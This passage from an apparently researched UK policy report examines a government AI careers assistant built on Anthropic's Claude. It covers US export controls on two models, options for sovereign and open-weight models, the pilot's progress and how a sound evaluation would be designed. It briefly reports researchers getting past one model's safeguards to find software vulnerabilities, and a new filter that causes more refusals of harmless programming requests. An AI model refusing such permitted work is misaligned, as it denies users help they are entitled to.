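Three days later the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, from using either model, wherever they were. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic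 Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the order was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. The company had an interest in playing down the problem, but it named the models it had tested, including two from OpenAI.

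The British government asked the US for an exemption. On 16 June, City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* cited a source in the Telegraph who said there was "zero chance" of special treatment for Britain. The German broadcaster DW later reported that the US had rejected the request. Narayan, the AI minister, said the most advanced AI had been "cut off for everyone in Britain" and called for more "sovereign AI capability". Peter Kyle, who had signed the memorandum with Anthropic 16 months earlier and was now business secretary, said Britain needed to speed up its own innovation.

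The order wasn't aimed at Britain. City AM reported that US officials had wanted Anthropic to withdraw the models altogether while they assessed the risk, and that they preferred to lift the controls for all countries at once. An exemption for Britain might also have been hard to apply, because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were British. But the US government did let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, four days before it lifted the controls on both models.

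Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July, almost three weeks after the order. Fortune (2026) reported that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said his officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic had also added a filter to block the technique in Amazon's report, and warned that this would lead to more refusals of harmless programming requests. Jobseekers would be unlikely to notice this change, but GDS might notice a similar one later if it affected questions about topics such as health or immigration.

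### Whether public services lost access

There appears to be no report of a British public service losing its AI tools in June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said customers could keep using all the company's other models. GOV.UK Chat used the much older Claude Sonnet 4 in its last pilot, and GDS is very unlikely to have since moved a public service to a model that was three days old.

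GDS may have another reason to be slow to adopt Fable. Anthropic introduced the model with a rule that it would keep customers' data for 30 days to help detect attempts to get around the safeguards. *'Safe' version of Anthropic's Mythos model hits market* (Koopman, 2026) reported that the rule covered all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. GDS has told the public that Anthropic can't see their questions to GOV.UK Chat. If the rule also applies to customers who use Fable through Amazon, Anthropic's change of terms would force GDS to turn the model down, negotiate different terms or change what it tells users.

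If the order had covered the version of Claude that GDS uses, the way GDS gets access to it would have given no legal protection. The order applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, so running the model in a British data centre would have made no difference. Greenberg Traurig warned companies to check for indirect access too, including through other firms' platforms. Cloud customers might have waited longer to get the models back, since Anthropic restored its own products first and promised only to restore access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft "as quickly as possible".

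Greenberg Traurig also pointed to a risk for software that automatically adopts the newest model. GDS can avoid this by choosing a fixed version and upgrading only after its own tests, though it would then be a little behind the best available technology. Key (2026), in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, worried that repeated bans would leave British technology companies slightly behind their competitors, but a jobseeker asking about childcare costs would lose very little by using last year's model.

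### Access since the controls ended

The controls are gone, but the US government still has influence over who gets new models. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reported that an executive order of 2 June had already asked AI companies to voluntarily submit models for 30 days of safety testing before general release. The think tank described recent policy as volatile and part of a move towards ad hoc control. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that frontier models, along with chips, were becoming instruments of American influence over allies.

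Replacing Claude with a model from OpenAI would not reduce this risk, because both companies could receive similar orders from Washington. In June, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models, reportedly because the US government asked it to. A second American supplier would still help if Anthropic raised its prices, had a long outage or went out of business.

Britain also now has less information of its own about new Claude models. The AI Security Institute tested both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their release. In September, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had not given the Institute early access to Mythos 5.1, although similar American organisations had received it. It was the first time the company had left the Institute out of such testing. When the controls ended in June,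 Anthropic had promised the US government more early access, along with staff and computing power for testing.

Mythos 5.1 is a restricted cybersecurity model, and nothing suggests that GDS would want it for careers advice. But Anthropic said in January that its work with the Institute would inform how it deployed Claude in the public sector. If the Institute also loses early access to the general models, GDS will have to rely more on its own tests and Anthropic's.

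The US government is also in a dispute with Anthropic, which refused to allow the armed forces unrestricted use of its tools. President Trump told agencies to phase out the company's products within six months, according to the law firm CMS, and the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that an appeals court upheld in September 2026. The International Bar Association's *Tech and the special relationship* treats the administration's tactics as a serious concern for Britain, because a government that can punish a supplier for its contract terms can also disrupt that supplier's customers abroad. There is little sign of such disruption yet, and American civilian agencies were buying more of Claude by the autumn.

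### The case for a British model

In the House of Lords on 16 June, four days after the order, Lord Tarassenko proposed that Britain train a language model of its own. He said the Alan Turing Institute, which he advises, could lead the work for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". The model could be trained on British data, such as material from the BBC and the Met Office, and would respect copyright. He expected the US to restrict access to its models again.

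A British model would protect the assistant from an American order against Anthropic, and officials could inspect how its developers had trained it. It would also almost certainly be weaker than Claude, since the leading companies spend far more. The size of that gap matters a great deal, because summarising a page about Universal Credit is fairly easy for a modern language model, while planning a career change over several conversations and using other software to do it is much harder. It is also unclear from Tarassenko's budget who would pay for the next version, and without a replacement the model would soon fall behind.

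The minister who answered him promised to look into the proposal but defended a different approach. She said sovereignty was "not just about controlling AI models" and meant having technologies that other countries couldn't do without. The government is spending £500 million on British AI companies and £1.1 billion on AI hardware to achieve this. Some of the money has gone to companies that develop models. The government presumably thinks the US would hesitate to cut off a country that supplied it with something essential.

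The events of June weakened the case for that approach. Britain could not get an exemption, even though it already had one of the few institutes in the world with early access to both models. However, the hardware plan is new, and bargaining power may not help much when the US is also withdrawing a model from its own citizens. *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* (Saran, 2026) covers the opposing argument that Britain can't rely on its allies and needs to build more of the technology itself, from chips to software.

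The UK government's £100 million competition for British AI firms won't produce a replacement for Claude any time soon. Its first four challenges, set out in August 2026 in *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, cover productivity in the health service, more efficient computing, AI for defence, and the security of AI agents. None is about GOV.UK or jobseekers, though more challenges are due to follow. The winners of the agent security challenge will work with the National Cyber Security Centre on tools for understanding and reducing the risks of agents. GDS might use such tools to check the assistant without relying on Anthropic.

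### Open-weight models and a fallback

GDS could become more independent sooner by using an open-weight model. Its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. Once GDS had a copy, the developer couldn't withdraw it, change it or raise the price. GDS could also keep the same version for years, so its test results would stay valid for longer.

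The government would have to pay for the computers and for staff to run them securely, and it would probably still depend on American chips. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and Tarassenko told the Lords that Britain shouldn't rely on them "for obvious reasons", which he didn't explain. Running a Chinese model on British servers would stop users' conversations from going to China, but it wouldn't remove any political slant or hidden weakness the model had picked up in training.

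GDS tested open models for GOV.UK Chat but chose Claude as the most accurate option that was fast enough. Those criteria are sensible for a trial, but they leave out the risk of losing access, which few people took seriously before June. The decision is hard to judge without the test scores. If the best open model gave accurate answers 88% of the time and Claude 90%, the government could reasonably accept the difference in return for more control. If the open model was accurate only 70% of the time, too many people would get bad advice. GDS said it keeps the choice under regular review, so it could add continued access to its criteria.

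It also doesn't have to use one model for everything. GOV.UK Chat's product manager said GDS uses smaller, more efficient models where it can. An open model might already be good enough to sort incoming questions or check an answer for personal data, and GDS staff would learn how to run one while Claude did the harder work.

Singapore's government faced the same question after the June order. Its digital ministry told parliament that frontier models were helpful for specific purposes such as advanced research, and that it would spread its use across several providers (MDDI, 2026). Helping someone find a training course doesn't obviously need a frontier model.

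The most practical protection for the assistant is probably a second model that GDS has already tested and can switch to within hours. It wouldn't have to do everything Claude does. During an interruption, it could explain official guidance, show jobseekers their saved plans and give them their Jobcentre's phone number, while GDS turned off any function that could change a record. GDS would have to retest this fallback each time it changed the main system.

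## How the pilot is staged and what is known of its progress

Ian Murray told Parliament on 16 March 2026 that GDS was already piloting the assistant and would soon finish the pilot. Seven weeks earlier, DSIT had expected a pilot to begin "later this year". As of 6 December 2026, the government doesn't appear to have published any results. The results matter because DSIT designed the project to stop if an early stage went badly.

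### Scan, Pilot, Scale

In its March 2025 market notice, DSIT planned "clear go/no-go gates within and between each stage" of Scan, Pilot and Scale. At a gate, officials review the evidence so far and decide whether to continue. For example, there might be one gate after the first prototype and a later one where officials would decide whether to offer the assistant nationwide.

The scan was over by August 2025. Besides the company talks and user research mentioned in the March notice, officials had built early prototypes and looked into what data already existed, according to *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home*. DSIT gave no findings from this work in either document, so it is unclear why it chose careers over, for example, moving home.

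DSIT wanted the pilot to test the assistant's value, technical feasibility and deliverability. It didn't define these terms, but the assistant would have value for a school leaver who wants an apprenticeship, for example, if she ended up with a better plan than she would have made with the existing website. It would be technically feasible if Claude could give her sound advice nearly every time. Deliverability depends more on the rest of government. Even an excellent prototype could fail if other departments won't share up-to-date data or nobody will pay for the service.

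DSIT doesn't seem to have published a pass mark for any gate, or said who decides whether the pilot passes. Without a pass mark set in advance, officials who have spent a year on a project could call almost any result promising. Murray said the final report on the pilot would consider accuracy, which is part of feasibility, and value. He did not list deliverability, where other government AI projects have struggled.

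The Government Digital Service's (GDS) *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2026) reviews a set of AI projects across government. Departments could run good pilots, and AI tools in the probation service had summarised more than 150,000 meetings. But moving beyond a pilot was slow and took a lot of resources. Teams often struggled to show value early, buy what they needed and prepare their data. GDS has therefore decided to focus on fewer, larger projects. It gave AI tutoring and NHS diagnostics as examples and didn't mention the jobseekers' assistant.

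Newer government guidance, the Cabinet Office's *Test, Learn and Grow Playbook* (October 2026), lets teams that have tested an idea change it and test again, or pause, as well as continue or stop. This is more realistic for a prototype, but it also makes it easier to continue a mediocre project.

### How the dates moved

| Date of statement | Pilot | National service |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | During 2025/26 | During 2026/27, for all groups of users |
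| August 2025 | Prototype over six to twelve months | From the end of 2027, if every stage succeeds |
| January 2026 | Expected to begin later in 2026 | No date |
| March 2026 | Under way and finishing soon, with an evaluation to follow | No date |

The government's financial year ends in March, so under the first plan the national service would have started by March 2027. The August 2025 plan delayed the start by roughly nine months.

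Even the end of 2027 looks ambitious. DSIT announced a supplier for an unpaid pilot more than five months after the tender, and a paid national contract would probably take longer. If GDS started a public trial in January 2027, spent three months recruiting people and followed them for another six, it would have employment results at the end of September. That would leave three months to analyse them, choose a supplier and prepare the service. The government could still meet the date by running the procurement during the trial, or by relying on accuracy and satisfaction scores before it knew whether the assistant had helped anyone find work.

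### The January and March statements

In January, DSIT wrote in *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services* that it expected a pilot "to begin later this year". In March, Murray wrote that GDS was running the pilot and would finish it soon, and that the government would then evaluate the concept to inform its future development.

Both statements can be literally true. They were made 48 days apart, so GDS had time to start a short pilot in February and nearly finish it by mid-March. GOV.UK Chat's app pilot, for comparison, lasted four weeks. But few readers of the January release would have expected that, and there seems to have been no public launch or call for volunteers between the two statements.

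"Pilot" may also have meant different things in the two statements. In August 2025 the government had described the tender as the start of the Pilot stage, which included building a prototype. By that definition, GDS was in the pilot as soon as it began work with Anthropic, whereas DSIT may have been thinking in January of a later trial with the public. Murray called the assistant a "concept" and said the pilot was about learning, which suits a small early test. The timing also fits AI Studio's test of its careers prototype on 16 to 24-year-olds, which had just finished when Rodger wrote about it in a post online by late March. But Rodger doesn't mention Anthropic, and Murray may have meant something larger than a round of user research.

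Another possibility is that Murray's answer confused the assistant with GOV.UK Chat. DSIT had not clearly distinguished the two in its March 2025 notice, and in October 2025 a peer who put a question to Lloyd assumed that Anthropic had won a contract for GOV.UK Chat. The Government Digital Service also published GOV.UK Chat's pilot results on the day Murray answered.

Still, Murray's description doesn't fit GOV.UK Chat well. He described a pilot that was still running, but both of GOV.UK Chat's pilots had ended. He also spoke of helping people through "complex life events", which is how the government usually describes the jobseeker assistant. GDS's post about the results also treated its experiments with agents as separate, ongoing work.

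The evidence suggests that Murray was describing a small early test, but it isn't conclusive. Knowing the start date and the number of participants would probably settle the question. If it was a prototype test, the pilot that DSIT announced in January may not have begun, with less than four weeks of the year left.

### What has come out since March

Besides the missing evaluation, there seems to have been no public trial of the assistant and no later parliamentary answer about it. The government's *Roadmap quarterly report* (2026) doesn't mention the assistant, although it covers January to March, when DSIT announced the partnership and GDS was running the pilot. It does include the end of a pilot of council services in the GOV.UK app. Trendall, who went through the roadmap's main commitments in July, didn't mention the assistant either.

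GDS continued to work on agents. Kowalczyk's post about the test agent with a map of government services was online by May. Kowalczyk wrote in another post that the agent AI Studio was trying out with the GOV.UK Chat team could also review what it had done.

The assistant could therefore become part of GOV.UK Chat instead of launching under its own name. That would be close to DSIT's original plan for the Scale stage, and the Government Digital Service was already exploring actions in GOV.UK Chat in December 2025. But no official appears to have said that the work with Anthropic will be used in GOV.UK Chat.

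The silence may also just be due to slow publication. The former business department tested Redbox, an AI tool for civil servants, from December 2024 to March 2025. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade published the evaluation, *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026), on 28 September 2026, 18 months after the trial ended. With a similar delay, the assistant's evaluation would appear in autumn 2027, shortly before the earliest date for a national service.

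It is also possible that the pilot disappointed and officials dropped the project without announcing it, though there is no direct evidence of this. The contract term estimated in the tender ended on 1 October 2026, and it is unclear whether the government has used its option to extend it. If the twelve months began only with the January announcement, they aren't over yet.

### Who is responsible after the reorganisation

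Labour stayed in power when Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer in July 2026, but the break-up of DSIT left no single body obviously responsible for the assistant.

Mann (2026) reports in *CMS dept regains digital brief; Nandy stays put* that Lisa Nandy is secretary of state at the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), which took over GDS, and that Murray is a minister under her. Murray, who answered for the pilot in March, therefore moved with the team running it. But the senior civil servant changed. Markson (2026) reports in *DCMS perm sec Susannah Storey becomes head of digital and data profession* that Storey, the top official at DCMS, took over as head of the government's digital profession from Emran Mian, who had held the same position at DSIT.

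Two directors general run GDS under Storey. In an interim organisation chart from September, DCMS (2026) put GOV.UK under Christine Bellamy and the Government Chief AI Officer under Emily Middleton. The assistant is meant to be part of GOV.UK, so Bellamy is probably the senior official in charge of it, but DCMS hasn't said so.

The Cabinet Office now leads on AI adoption, and the government's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) lists Louise Haigh as the minister in charge. The Cabinet Office also announced an AI Taskforce at the centre of government to drive overall strategy. The division of responsibilities isn't clear-cut, as Middleton's official biography, *Emily Middleton* (2024, updated this October), still lists "the public sector adoption of AI" among her responsibilities at DCMS.

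Narayan's post as AI minister is split between the Cabinet Office and the business department. In September, Chi Onwurah, chair of the science and technology committee, wrote to him. Part of her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), was about Matt Clifford, who wrote the action plan that recommended Scan, Pilot, Scale. Anthropic had since given him a global lobbying role, and he intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest". Her complaint was about ARIA, and nothing suggests that Clifford helped choose Anthropic for the assistant. But such close ties are a good reason for someone outside both GDS and Anthropic to evaluate the pilot.

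For now, Murray and DCMS are the obvious ones to ask for the pilot's results. A decision to expand the service nationally would probably also involve the Cabinet Office, the DWP because of its claimants, and the Treasury if it needed new money. The government has not said which of them would make the final decision.

### What a sound evaluation would measure

To justify a national service, the government would have to show that the assistant improves on what jobseekers already have, which now includes GOV.UK Chat for anyone with the app. The fairest test would be to ask for volunteers, give the assistant to a randomly chosen half of them and make the others wait a year. During that year, both groups could use GOV.UK Chat, the website and their work coaches as usual. GDS should publish its plan, including what would count as success, before anyone signs up.

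The trial would have to be much larger than GDS's earlier ones. If 30% of jobseekers would find work within six months anyway, and the assistant raised this to 33%, a trial would need about 3,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This follows from the usual formula, 15.7 × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*², where *p* is the rate of finding work without the assistant (0.30) and *d* is the effect (0.03). A trial with 641 users, as in GOV.UK Chat's app pilot, split into two equal groups, could reliably detect only an effect of about ten percentage points or more, far larger than trials of online advice have generally found.

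GDS would need even more people if it randomly chose whom to invite instead of starting with volunteers. If take-up were 27%, as it was for France's Bob Emploi, a three-point effect on users would average 0.8 points across everyone invited, and each group would need about 50,000 people.

Benefits and careers specialists could check the assistant's advice in a random sample of real conversations. They could also check advice from work coaches, without being told which advice came from the assistant, to compare it with the people claimants ask now. They would need to count serious errors separately, because an ordinary accuracy score counts a missing link the same as advice that costs someone a month's benefit. The sample would have to be large, since it takes about 3,000 conversations without a serious error to show that such errors probably occur in fewer than one in 1,000.

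Good advice also has to lead users to act. GDS gave people timed tasks when it tested GOV.UK Chat, and it could do the same here, for example by asking them to find a part-time payroll course that fits around school hours and start an application. During the main trial, it could ask colleges how many users had enrolled, if those users agreed. GDS shouldn't treat the end of a conversation as a completed task, because the user may have given up.

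The average time people take to find a job can be a misleading measure of whether the assistant helps. Suppose that 40 out of 100 people without the assistant find a job within six months, after three months on average. Among 100 people with the assistant, 40 find a job just as quickly, and another ten find one after five months. The average rises from 3 months to 3.4, so the assistant appears to have slowed people down, even though ten more of them are working. GDS could avoid this by comparing the share of each group in work after three, six and 12 months. Payroll tax records would be more reliable for this than a survey, and would show how much people earned and whether the job lasted, but they would leave out the self-employed.

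GDS would also have to deliberately recruit people with low digital skills, since GOV.UK Chat's iPhone-only app pilot probably missed most of them. Jobcentres and libraries could help find people who would struggle to install the app, and GDS should report these people's results separately. If the assistant raised employment by five percentage points among the most confident 80% of users and lowered it by five points among the rest, the average would still rise by three points. To detect a three-point effect among people with low digital skills, GDS would need about 3,700 of them in each group, assuming they too normally had a 30% chance of finding work.
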